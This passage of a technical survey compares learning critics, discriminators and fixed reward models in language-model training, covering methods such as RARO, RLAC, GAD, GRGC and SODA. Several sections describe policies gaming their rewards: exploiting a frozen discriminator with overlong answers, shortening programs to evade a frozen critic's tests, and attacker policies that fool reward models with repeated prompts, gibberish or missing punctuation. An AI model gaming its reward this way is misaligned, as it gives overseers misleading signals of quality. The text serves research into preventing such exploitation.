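Damani and colleagues measured variety directly and found that the discriminator largely preserved it. They compared each policy's mix of story labels with that of human stories, and they calculated the entropy of each labeled feature, which is highest when the policy uses all the labels equally often.

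A KL penalty was a weaker remedy. Damani and colleagues tried it without the discriminator, at coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The strongest penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but limited the gain in win rate, and the policy trained with the discriminator produced stories that were closer still. They argue that the penalty acts on one token at a time, while a habit such as an ominous tone belongs to the whole story and may barely change the probability of any single word. Their measure counts each feature separately, so it could miss a plot twist shared by two hundred stories with varied genres and tones.

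Other evidence is indirect. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the policy's entropy and the discriminator's accuracy over several rounds and found no obvious sign of collapse. The discriminator's accuracy kept dropping after policy updates, and the paper argues that a repetitive policy would have been easy to recognize. But accuracy would also drop if the policy switched to a new repetitive pattern that the discriminator hadn't yet learned, as in the ring of clusters.

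Cai and colleagues, Chi and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues report no measure of variety for their language models. Ma and colleagues had every policy choose its most likely word at each step, so each gave only one answer per prompt and the results could not reveal a loss of variety. The results do show that GAD's lead over supervised training does not depend on less random sampling, because GAD still had the higher average for both policies and all three judges, although in one case by only 0.1 points.

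## When the critic's verdicts stop carrying information

A policy can learn from a critic only if the critic rewards better answers to a prompt more than worse ones. If the critic catches every answer, or is allowed to abstain and always does, there are no differences in reward to learn from. If it has to guess, the rewards differ for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Critics that always win and critics that guess

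In one simple setup, a critic labels each answer "expert" or "policy", and the policy earns 1 for every answer labeled "expert". If the critic catches 99 percent of the policy's answers, the chance that it catches all 16 in a GRPO group is $0.99^{16}$, or 85 percent. All 16 rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero. At a catch rate of 90 percent, this happens in only 19 percent of groups, so the training signal can disappear quickly once the critic gets close to perfect. A policy that fools the critic 99 percent of the time has the same problem, because every answer earns 1 in 85 percent of its groups.

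The few groups whose rewards vary then have a large influence on training. Most of them contain a single answer that the critic accepted. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that answer gets an advantage of 3.9, the highest possible in a group of 16, and each of the others gets −0.26. The answer may have been the best of the 16, or the critic may have made a random mistake.

When the policy writes as well as the expert, even the best critic is right only half the time, so the rewards are random. Their effects cancel out over many groups, but each update is as large as one based on real differences, so the policy moves in random directions and may lose some of what it has learned. Cai and colleagues saw unstable training of this kind when their critic judged one answer at a time.

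In *RLAC*, the critic is prompted to name exactly one error in a biography, even if it has none, but a validator rejects false accusations so that the policy keeps its reward. The critic can still find real errors too often. Suppose that each of its four proposals exposes an error with probability 0.4, independently, and that a biography must survive all four to count as a preferred answer. The chance that at least one of ten biographies survives is then 75 percent. If the probability rises to 0.6, the chance falls to 23 percent, and DPO has no preferred answer to learn from on the remaining prompts.

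### Comparing two answers and allowing a tie

RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, has no validator, so it needs another safeguard. Its critic compares the policy's answer with the expert's and can rate them a tie.

In the DeepMath experiments, the expert's answer is just a final result. A critic that sees only the policy's result has to solve the problem to judge it, but a critic that sees both results can check whether they agree. If they do, the right verdict is a tie. The critic has to work out which one is correct only if they differ.

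The critic earns 0.55 for calling a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward whenever the critic is less than 55 percent sure of its best guess. For poetry, a tie earns only 0.5, which is never more than the expected reward for the best guess. The critic therefore has little reason to call a tie on the task where its rewards were least stable, though Cai and colleagues did not test whether a higher reward for ties would have improved stability.

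The policy earns 0.6 for a tie. If the critic chooses instead and is right with probability $p$, the policy earns $1-p$ on average, which is 0.45 when $p$ is 0.55. If the policy then becomes slightly harder to tell from the expert and the critic switches to declaring a tie, the policy's expected reward rises from 0.45 to 0.6. Ties also make the reward less noisy. If the critic declares a tie 70 percent of the time and guesses otherwise, the standard deviation of the policy's reward is 0.28, compared with 0.50 if it always guesses. RARO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would scale the remaining noise back up.

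On DeepMath, the expert's answer is always correct, so the policy can at best match it and get a reward of 0.6. The policy gets the full reward of 1 only when the critic makes a mistake, such as preferring a wrong answer that looks convincing. Training the critic should make such mistakes rarer.

### What each part contributes

Cai and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

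| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Without the tie option | 38.6 |
| One answer at a time instead of a pair | 36.9 |
| Without written reasoning by the critic | 35.9 |

Removing the critic's reasoning lowered accuracy by about twice the standard error of the difference. Removing the tie option lowered it by 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence for pairing answers is stronger than the evidence for ties but weaker than the evidence for reasoning. If a critic that labels single answers also has no tie option, as is presumably the case, pairing by itself accounts for only 1.7 points. The training curves support pairing more clearly, since the policy's reward fluctuated much more without it.

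Without written reasoning, the critic rated every pair a tie. A tie earns it 0.55, and without reasoning its chance of picking the correct result is rarely above 55 percent, so a tie is usually its best option. The policy then earns 0.6 for every answer, which gives it nothing to learn from. The critic can't recover either, because GRPO compares the rewards of its verdicts on the same pair, and these are identical when every verdict is a tie. The policy still scored above the untrained model's 29.6 percent, perhaps because it learned something before the verdicts all became ties.

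In the full method, ties settled at about 70 percent of verdicts after about 150 steps. Many of those ties must have involved wrong answers, because ties on correct answers would make up only about 41 percent of verdicts if the policy was right about as often in training as on the test problems. A tie often meant that the critic could not decide, and the policy received as much reward for those wrong answers as for correct ones. Training still worked because the critic rejected enough of the other wrong answers.

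The exact values of the tie rewards had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy on validation problems was 41.1, 42.0 and 40.7 percent when the critic's tie reward was 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60, and 40.8, 40.2 and 42.0 percent when the policy's was 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. When the policy's tie reward is 0.2, a wrong answer that the critic prefers earns five times as much as a correct answer that ties. Accuracy hardly fell even at that setting, which suggests that the policy did not find a reliable way to make the critic prefer wrong answers.

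### The start of training

A critic can also be uninformative because it hasn't learned its task yet. *RLAC* explains the early dip in the accuracy of its biographies this way. Its validator reduced the effect by rejecting the critic's mistaken claims of error. A discriminator has no such check, so its initial preferences enter the policy's reward directly, however arbitrary they are.

The usual remedy is a warm-up stage that trains the discriminator before its scores are used as rewards. GAD, the method from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* for matching a stronger teacher's text, warms up the policy and the discriminator together. Leaving out either model's warm-up lowered the score on chat prompts like those in training, but on three other sets of instructions the discriminator's warm-up mattered far more than the policy's. The average score on those three sets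 was 50.0 with the full method, 49.7 without the policy's warm-up, and 47.7 without the discriminator's. Supervised training alone scored 48.3, which was better than adversarial training without the discriminator's warm-up.

A discriminator trained for too long against a weak policy may identify every generated text once the policy starts to learn from it. Warming up both models together is meant to keep them evenly matched.

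RARO has no separate warm-up stage. Its critic is an instruction-tuned model prompted to say which answer is better, so it has some ability to judge from the first step. Cai and colleagues suggest pretraining the critic to speed up learning.

### Scores that barely differ within a group

GAD's discriminator gives each answer a numerical score, so two different answers rarely get the same reward, but their scores can be so close that their order is mostly noise. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to a mismatch between two comparisons. The discriminator learns by comparing the teacher's answer with the policy's, while GRPO compares the policy's answers with one another.

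Let $r_T$ be the score of the teacher's answer and $r_1, \dots, r_N$ the scores of the policy's answers to the same prompt. The discriminator minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(1 + \exp(r_i - r_T)\big)$$

Each term is a convex function of $r_i$, so spreading the policy's scores out around the same average always raises the loss. For a given teacher score and average, the loss is lowest when all the policy's answers score the same. If the teacher's answer scores 2, the loss is 0.127 when two policy answers both score 0 and 0.181 when they score 1 and −1.

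Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not mean that the scores must collapse, because the teacher's score and the average also change in training. Collapse is also not inevitable because, when the teacher and the policy sometimes write similar answers, raising the teacher's scores also raises the scores of the policy answers that resemble them. The ideal discriminator gives the policy's answers different scores, according to how much likelier each one is to come from the teacher than from the policy. The pressure toward equal scores should matter most when the two models' answers are easy to tell apart, since the discriminator can then reject all of the policy's answers without ranking them.

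GRPO makes the problem worse when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores. Suppose each score contains random noise of about 0.05. If the group's standard deviation is 1, the noise changes the advantages by about 0.05. If it is 0.1, the noise changes them by about 0.5, half the typical size of an advantage.

Cui and colleagues measured how often this happens by training Qwen2.5-3B with GAD for 1,500 steps on answers from GPT-5-Chat. They counted a group as flat if the standard deviation of its scores was less than 15 percent of the standard deviation of all scores in the same step. About 8.5 percent of groups were flat, and this share barely changed between the first, middle and last 500 steps. For Llama-3.2-1B, doubling the number of answers per prompt reduced the share only from 8.0 to 6.8 percent, and doubling the number of prompts per update reduced it only to 7.9 percent.

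### Forcing the scores apart

Their remedy, Groupwise Reward Geometry Conditioning (GRGC), has two parts. The first adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss. It sorts the scores in a group from lowest to highest, $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(N)}$, and compares them with evenly chosen quantiles of a normal distribution around the group's mean $\mu$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(r_{(j)} - \mu - q_j\big)^2, \qquad q_j = \Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{j - 0.5}{N}\Big)$$

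Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rank into a position on the normal curve. In a group of eight, the four highest targets lie 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above the mean, and the other four lie equally far below it. A group whose scores are nearly equal gets a large penalty. Adding the same number to every score does not change the penalty, so it depends only on differences within the group.

The second part changes the rewards just before GRPO computes the advantages. It subtracts the group's mean from each score, divides by the standard deviation to get $z$, and replaces $z$ with $\text{sign}(z)\,|z|^{1.5}$. This keeps the scores in the same order but moves the extremes further from the middle. In a group that matches the targets exactly, the gap between the two highest advantages grows from 0.70 to 1.01. The policy update then depends more on the best and worst answers and less on those in between.

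With both parts, the share of flat groups stayed below 2 percent throughout the 1,500-step run, and each flat group had eight identical answers, which no discriminator could separate. The rankings also became more robust to noise. With 10 percent noise added, the top answer stayed on top in 91.3 percent of groups, compared with 79.5 percent for ordinary GAD.

The table gives scores on chat prompts from a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, where 50 means equal to a reference answer. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat.

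| Policy | Untrained | Supervised training | GAD | GAD with GRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.9 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.5 | 43.0 | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.5 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 49.1 |

GRGC raised GAD's scores by 1.3 to 2.6 points. For all four policies, this was more than GAD had added over supervised training, and for Llama-3.2-1B, GAD without GRGC was slightly worse than supervised training. GRGC also scored highest on three other sets of prompts and with a second teacher, Doubao-Seed-2.0. It increased the time per step by less than 0.2 percent.

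Longer answers don't explain the gains. Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the chat prompts averaged 438 tokens with GAD and 328 with GRGC, compared with the teacher's 329. Noisy rewards may lead a policy to write longer answers, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause of the difference.

Tests without a judge model also favor GRGC. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, Qwen2.5-3B met all the instructions in 71.0 percent of cases with GRGC and 68.4 percent with GAD. On 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B was 46.4 percent before training, 44.0 percent with GAD and 49.6 percent with GRGC. Either difference between the methods could be due to chance, but GRGC also scored higher than GAD on two other mathematics tests after separate training on long solutions.

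Cui and colleagues had the judge grade the same answers five times, which measures the judge's randomness but not the variation between training runs. Their tests of different penalty weights give a rough idea of that variation. Qwen2.5-3B scored between 50.10 and 50.22 with penalty weights from 0.005 to 0.05, so a gain of almost two points is unlikely to be due to chance differences between runs.

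The penalty and the power transformation work best together. After one pass of adversarial training, the penalty alone lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 48.4 to 47.5, the power transformation alone raised it to 48.9, and both together raised it to 50.2. After a second pass, the model scored 49.6 with the penalty alone. The spread may matter more than the normal shape of the distribution. The smaller Qwen model scored 47.0 with evenly spaced targets, 46.8 with a penalty on the variance alone, and 47.4 with the normal targets.

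RARO lets the critic treat answers as equal, whereas GRGC penalizes the discriminator for doing so, even when the answers are equally good. The penalty sets how far apart the scores should be but not which answer should come first, so a discriminator with no real preference could satisfy it by ranking answers by length. The better grades suggest that the discriminator's rankings were mostly useful in these experiments. A simpler option, which RARO uses, is not to divide by the standard deviation, so that groups with nearly equal scores have little effect on the policy. Cui and colleagues don't include this option in their comparisons.

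### Warning signs in training logs

The average catch rate can hide groups in which every answer gets the same reward. If the critic catches every answer to half of the prompts and none of the answers to the other half, the average is 50 percent, but no group contains a difference in reward to learn from. Logging the share of groups in which all rewards are equal is more useful.

When the critic has to choose between two answers, a catch rate near 50 percent can mean either that the policy has caught up with the expert or that the critic has stopped working. Trainers can tell these apart by giving the critic some answers from the untrained policy, which a working critic should still recognize.

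In RARO, the policy still learned with a steady tie rate of 70 percent, but a rate approaching 100 percent means that learning is about to stop. The average reward can rise even as this happens, because a policy that ties every time earns 0.6 per answer, compared with 0.5 from a critic that guesses. The spread of rewards within each group, however, falls to zero.

For critics that give numerical scores, Cui and colleagues tracked two warning signs: the share of flat groups, using the 15 percent threshold, and the share of groups in which the top two scores differ by less than 8 percent of the range between the best and worst scores. Groups of identical answers should be counted separately, because identical answers should get equal scores. The discriminator's loss is a poor substitute for either measure, since it can improve while the groups become flatter.

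A penalty like the one in GRGC makes the spread of scores less useful as a warning, because it keeps the scores apart even when the discriminator can't distinguish better answers from worse ones. Trainers then need to check the ranking itself, for instance by using a separate judge model to compare the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from a sample of groups.

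## How learning critics compare with fixed reward models

Unlike a fixed reward model, a learning critic needs a warm-up stage, a store of old answers and regular checks that its verdicts are still informative. This extra work is worthwhile only if the critic produces a better policy or lets training run longer before the policy gets worse. A comparison can easily confuse these two benefits. Training against a fixed reward model often improves a policy for a while and then makes it worse, but a trainer can avoid the decline by stopping in time. Measuring the policies only at the end of a long run therefore can't show whether the learning critic ever led to better answers than the best policy trained against the fixed model.

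The comparisons also differ in how many things they change. Some compare a learning critic with an unrelated reward model that has different training data and no access to facts. Others freeze the critic and change nothing else.

### A preference model on biographies

*RLAC* compares its adversarial critic with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on general preference data. The critic selects one fact for a tool to look up in Wikipedia, while ArmoRM gives each answer a single score. The table shows the share of facts that are correct according to FactScore. The table also includes FactTune-FS, which uses no critic and looks up every fact.

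| Texts | Untrained | ArmoRM | FactTune-FS | Adversarial critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 4 sentences, Qwen3-4B | 0.610 | 0.626 | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| Biographies, 8 sentences, Qwen3-4B | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.775 | 0.817 |
| Biographies, 4 sentences, Qwen3-8B | 0.696 | 0.654 | 0.786 | 0.796 |
| Biographies, 8 sentences, Qwen3-8B | 0.653 | 0.723 | 0.867 | 0.889 |
| Medical conditions, 8 sentences, Qwen3-4B | 0.909 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.955 |

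The critic's lead over ArmoRM on biographies is much larger than the variation between seeds. With Qwen3-4B writing eight-sentence biographies, the critic averaged 0.831 over three seeds and ArmoRM averaged 0.705, with standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.013. On medical conditions, the critic led by only 0.018, and each method was run once.

Most of the lead on biographies probably comes from access to Wikipedia rather than from the critic's learning. FactTune-FS, which has the same lookup tool but no critic, accounts for 0.144 of the 0.166 gap on Qwen3-8B's longer biographies, and for 70 to 93 percent of the gap across the four biography settings. ArmoRM can't look anything up, so it can judge a birth date only from what its weights contain. FactScore also supplied both the critic's training verdicts and the final grades, which gave the adversarial method a further advantage.

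Training with ArmoRM also increased the number of facts in Qwen3-4B's four-sentence biographies from 16.5 to 23.2. Of these, 14.5 were correct and 8.7 incorrect, compared with 10.5 and 3.0 for the policy trained with the adversarial critic. A reader who wants reliable text would choose the critic-trained policy. The experiment graded only facts, so it doesn't show whether readers would find the ArmoRM biographies better written.

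*RLAC* also plots accuracy against the policy's KL divergence from the model before training. With the adversarial critic, accuracy rose as the policy moved away from that model. With ArmoRM, the policy moved without a matching gain in accuracy, and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. The paper treats this as evidence of reward hacking, but the curves leave out ArmoRM's own score, and a policy that had learned to write more clearly would also move without getting more facts right. To show hacking, the experiment would need to measure the general quality that ArmoRM is supposed to reward and find that it stalled or fell while ArmoRM's score rose.

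### A reward model for code

For programming, the fixed reward model was AceCodeRM-7B, which its developers had trained on about 300,000 preference pairs. The AceCoder-RM method trains a policy against this model. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and MBPP is a similar set.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Untrained | AceCoder-RM | Adversarial critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | HumanEval | 91.5 | 89.0 | 93.3 |
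| | MBPP | 82.8 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| | Average of nine results | 55.1 | 55.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | HumanEval | 83.5 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| | MBPP | 80.4 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| | Average of nine results | 50.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |

*RLAC* singles out the drop from 91.5 to 89.0 on HumanEval, a difference of four problems out of 164, as a sign of reward hacking. But the same policy gained 3.2 points on MBPP, where it beat the policy trained with the adversarial critic, and its overall average hardly changed. The runs starting from the Base model are better evidence of harm, because scores fell on seven of the nine benchmarks and the average fell by 1.7 points.

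As with the biographies, the two methods had different information. AceCodeRM-7B reads a program and predicts whether it is right, while the critic's tests are run on the program. AceCoder-Rule runs a fixed set of tests without a critic. Judging by its averages, running tests accounts for 3.2 points of the adversarial critic's 4.1-point lead over AceCoder-RM in the Base runs, and for 0.6 points of its 1.3-point lead in the Instruct runs. However, AceCoder-RM had eleven times as many training problems.

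### Freezing the critic on biographies

*RLAC* ran a cleaner test on eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-4B. It kept the same critic, validator and prompts but stopped the critic from learning.

| Critic | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Learning | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The policies trained with the frozen and learning critics were effectively tied on the share of facts that were correct. The frozen critic's policy scored 0.008 higher, but this is half the standard deviation between seeds for the learning critic, and the test covers only 50 people. The difference in the number of correct facts is much more reliable. The learning critic's policy wrote 3.8 more, with a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.31, although the frozen critic's result comes from a single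 run.

*RLAC* concludes that the frozen critic inflated precision without a real gain in factual accuracy, but that depends on how accuracy is judged. The paper's own goal is a fully correct biography. If errors were independent, the frozen critic's policy would write one about 1.6 percent of the time ($0.825^{21.5}$) and the learning critic's policy about 0.5 percent ($0.817^{26.4}$). By this measure the frozen critic did better, though both policies almost always fail. Readers who want information would probably prefer the longer biographies from the learning critic's policy, since 78 percent of the 4.9 extra facts in them were correct.

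The policy trained with the frozen critic wrote less, which is surprising because the pressure to leave things out should grow as a critic improves. Perhaps the frozen critic kept flagging the same kinds of claim, and the policy learned to avoid being flagged by dropping them, along with correct facts of the same kind.

The effect of learning is clearer in the critics' own records. By the end of training, about 81 percent of the facts that the frozen critic flagged as wrong were correct. Flagging facts at random would have given about 82.5 percent, so the frozen critic had become almost useless at finding errors. The learning critic's figure was about 60 percent, against 81.7 percent for random flagging.

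This also explains why freezing the critic reduced accuracy so little. The validator still checks every claim the critic flags, so even a critic that picks facts at random gives the policy a valid, if noisy, reward. The policy can learn to make errors that a frozen critic misses, but the validator rejects any false claim the critic does flag.

### Freezing the critic on code

On code, *RLAC* measured the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real error. Over three rounds, this share fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent with a frozen critic but stayed above 39 percent with a learning critic. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations of earlier ones, and the policy avoided detection by simplifying or shortening its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

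A falling detection rate doesn't prove that the policy is evading the critic, because a better policy also makes fewer errors. But the policy trained with the learning critic ended up at least as good as the one trained with the fixed critic, and the learning critic still found more errors, so evasion of the fixed critic is the more likely explanation. However, each critic examined a different policy's programs. Running both critics on the same programs would show how much of the difference comes from the critics rather than the policies.

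The difference between the learning and frozen critics' effects on the finished policy is too small to measure with this benchmark. HumanEval rose from 91.5 to 92.1 (151 problems solved) with the frozen critic and to 93.3 (153 problems) with the learning one. Scores in this range have a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of problems alone. Even if the two policies differed on only two problems, the one trained with the learning critic would win both by chance a quarter of the time.

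Another run in the same paper shows how easily a gap of this size can appear. When GPT-4o wrote the reference solutions instead of a Qwen model, the policy with the learning critic scored 92.1 on HumanEval, matching the frozen critic's result. The paper compares the learning and frozen critics only on HumanEval, not on the more stable average over nine results. In *Code-A1*, a learning critic was also barely better than a fixed set of tests from an already trained critic.

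### A frozen discriminator

Freezing does much more damage when no validator stands behind the critic. In GAD, a discriminator scores how much an answer resembles the teacher's, and the policy trains on that score. Chi and colleagues tested a frozen version in three steps:

1. The policy trained on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data.
2. With the policy held still, the discriminator trained for two passes to tell its answers from the teacher's.
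3. The discriminator's weights stayed fixed from then on, and the policy trained against its scores.

When the discriminator was fixed, the policy began to exploit it after about 300 steps with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers to the test prompts averaged 329 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, training ran for thousands of steps without similar exploitation.

The frozen discriminator had learned only from answers the policy wrote immediately after supervised training. The policy wasn't yet writing 1,300-token answers, so the discriminator couldn't learn that they were too long.

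Chi and colleagues give no quality score for the frozen run, so the test shows that training became unstable but not how good the policy was before that. Someone training against a fixed reward model would normally stop early, and a checkpoint from step 200 might have been competitive. For their main results, Chi and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length, which suggests that length had to be monitored even with a learning discriminator.

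In a similar test that measured quality, Wiliński and colleagues found that a frozen discriminator made the policy worse and a refitted one made it better. *CoRe* (2026) reports a comparable failure in a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained against a fixed reward model. Within a few hundred updates, the generator had moved to a region where every output scored highly, and image quality declined as the reward rose. The paper's remedy is to keep refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples.

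### Replacing the discriminator with a fixed set of old answers

The strongest evidence against the need for a learning critic comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, who set out to match GAD without a discriminator or reinforcement learning. They used the same teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and the same prompts. Their method works as follows:

1. The untrained policy writes one answer to each of about 192,000 prompts. This takes less than 30 minutes on four processors.
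2. The policy trains on the teacher's answers, as in ordinary supervised training.
3. One pass of DPO raises the probability of the teacher's answers relative to the policy's own answers from step 1.

The old answers never change. The method assumes the teacher's answer is always better, which is reasonable when a small model learns from GPT-5-Chat. The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave, averaged over four sets of prompts, where 50 means the answer was as good as GPT-4o's own.

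| Policy | Untrained | Supervised training | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.4 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.9 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 51.3 |

SODA scored higher than GAD in 14 of the 16 combinations of policy and prompt set, tied in one and lost in one. Its average lead was 0.9 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on eight H100 processors, SODA took about 4 hours and GAD about 40. SODA also needed less memory per processor (36.6 gigabytes against GAD's 50.4) because it has no discriminator to store and train.

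SODA's lead over GAD in quality is less certain than its savings. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper, where the policy sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.8. SODA's policies always chose the most likely word, which tends to make answers more consistent. GPT-4o also graded SODA's answers in both presentation orders to cancel any bias toward the first answer. These differences could account for the 0.9-point lead. The researchers could have rerun GAD's evaluation, since they had a GAD-trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared its internal activations with SODA's. Later versions of GAD might also close the gap. Ma and colleagues' buffer of old answers and Cui and colleagues' score-spreading method each added between 1 and 2.6 points to GAD in their own experiments, which used other judges.

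Supervised training uses only good answers. GAD adds the policy's own answers as bad examples, along with a discriminator that keeps learning from them. SODA keeps the bad examples but has no discriminator that keeps learning, and it does about as well as GAD. On these chat prompts, most of GAD's advantage over supervised training may therefore come simply from having bad examples.

The bad examples have to come from the policy itself. On the chat prompts, Qwen2.5-3B scored 49.2 with its own old answers, 48.0 with answers from an untrained Llama model, and 47.7 with deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.2-3B were 49.1, 48.2 and 46.9. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answers, which achieves little if the policy would never have written them.

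A further experiment seems to directly contradict the case for learning critics. Chen and colleagues replaced the old answers partway through training with fresh ones from the current policy. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell to 48.5 with replacement at step 100 and to 47.8 at step 200. Llama-3.2-3B's fell to 48.1 and 47.4. They attribute the drops to the policy having improved by then, so that its new answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's.

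This may be a weakness of DPO rather than of fresh answers. DPO treats every rejected answer as equally bad, so it pushes down even a good new one. A discriminator scores each answer separately, and GRPO can then reinforce the better ones. With fixed pairs, DPO's updates also shrink as the policy moves away from its original outputs, because it ranks the pairs correctly by a growing margin. The policy never samples new answers to find a higher score, which removes the usual route to reward hacking, although DPO can still overoptimize in longer runs.

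SODA has been tried only with teachers far stronger than the policy. Chen and colleagues expect trouble with policies of about 72 billion parameters or more, whose first attempts may rival the teacher's. The method also needs a teacher's answer for every training prompt. The closest test on creative writing instead favored RARO's learning critic, which did far better on poems than iterative DPO, a method that resembles SODA but refreshes the policy's answers each round.

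### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Periodic retraining is a middle ground between a fixed reward model and one that learns at every step. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a policy against a reward model based on human preferences. In iterated RLHF, people then compare answers from the new policy, the trainer fits a new reward model, and training starts again.

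In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Most results are averages over eight seeds.

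Retraining greatly reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it in any version. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Further gains were small after three rounds.

Their experiments varied three choices that anyone who trains a learning critic also has to make:

- **Which preferences to train on.** Keeping the data from all rounds worked best. Training on the latest round alone, or on a sample of constant size, was clearly worse at KL divergences between 50 and 200.
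- **Which reward models to use.** Averaging the scores or weights of all the reward models so far was no better than using the latest one, at least with the small reward models. With larger ones, combining several came close to the result of keeping all the data.
- **Where to start the policy.** Going back to the supervised model at the start of each round was the most reliable option. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

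The advantage of keeping all the data matches the experience with replay buffers. The result on starting points is more worrying, because GAD, RARO and RLAC all continue training the current policy. But their critics update after every step or round of sampling, before the policy can change much, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps against an unchanged reward model. Their result suggests that corrections have to come early. A better reward model may not fix a policy that has already gone wrong, partly because long optimization makes the policy's output less varied.

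Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated retraining may not converge. They call a reward model stable if retraining it on the answers of a policy trained against it would produce the same reward model. Earlier theory guarantees convergence to a stable reward model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition because a slight change in scores may make a completely different kind of answer the best one.

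After the one-time correction by Baldo and colleagues, by contrast, the policy found new tricks. The preference pairs they added penalized a list of known tricks, whereas each round of iterated RLHF collects judgments on the policy's current outputs. Iterated RLHF also uses four times as many labels as a single round, so training the first reward model on that many labels from the start would probably produce some of the same improvement.

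### Attacking the reward model beforehand

Another option is to look for a reward model's weaknesses before the real training begins. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy, the attacker, to write bad answers that the reward model likes. To recognize bad answers without human help, they use a second reward model. With $R_1$ for the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ for the score from the other one, the attacker's reward is

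$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of the starting policy's answers to the prompt. The attacker therefore has to score above this average on $R_1$ and as low as possible on $R_2$. The weight $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1, and the constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

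The attacks worked on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100, 83 and 79 percent of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an attack, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies could train against the hardened reward model for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. The best quality they reached improved only slightly, so the main benefit is having more time to stop training before quality declines. Accuracy on a standard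 test of reward models barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0 percent.

The whole procedure took 672 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Each round trains another attacker and another reward model, which together use about as many GPU-hours as a full run of ordinary RLHF.

An attacker can find flaws that a normal policy would take a long time to reach. In the synthetic tests, a policy that had trained for too long mostly wrote good answers with small quirks, such as excessive formatting. But the hardened reward model is fixed once training starts, so it can't adapt to habits that the attacker missed. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker misses answers that both reward models overrate. If both prefer long answers, for example, this method won't correct that preference.

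### Updating the reward model at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model together with the policy on mathematical problems. The reward model scores the policy's solution using the question and a reference answer, and GRPO trains the policy on those scores. At each step, the reward model also learns from new pairs of solutions. The preferred solution in each pair comes from the policy and has passed a rule-based checker, and the other is a copy that another language model has altered to reach a wrong result.

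The design follows from a test of the checker. Of the solutions it accepted, 96 percent were correct, but it accepted only 63 percent of all correct solutions because it often failed to extract answers in unusual formats. The solutions it accepts are therefore good training examples, but many of those it rejects are also correct.

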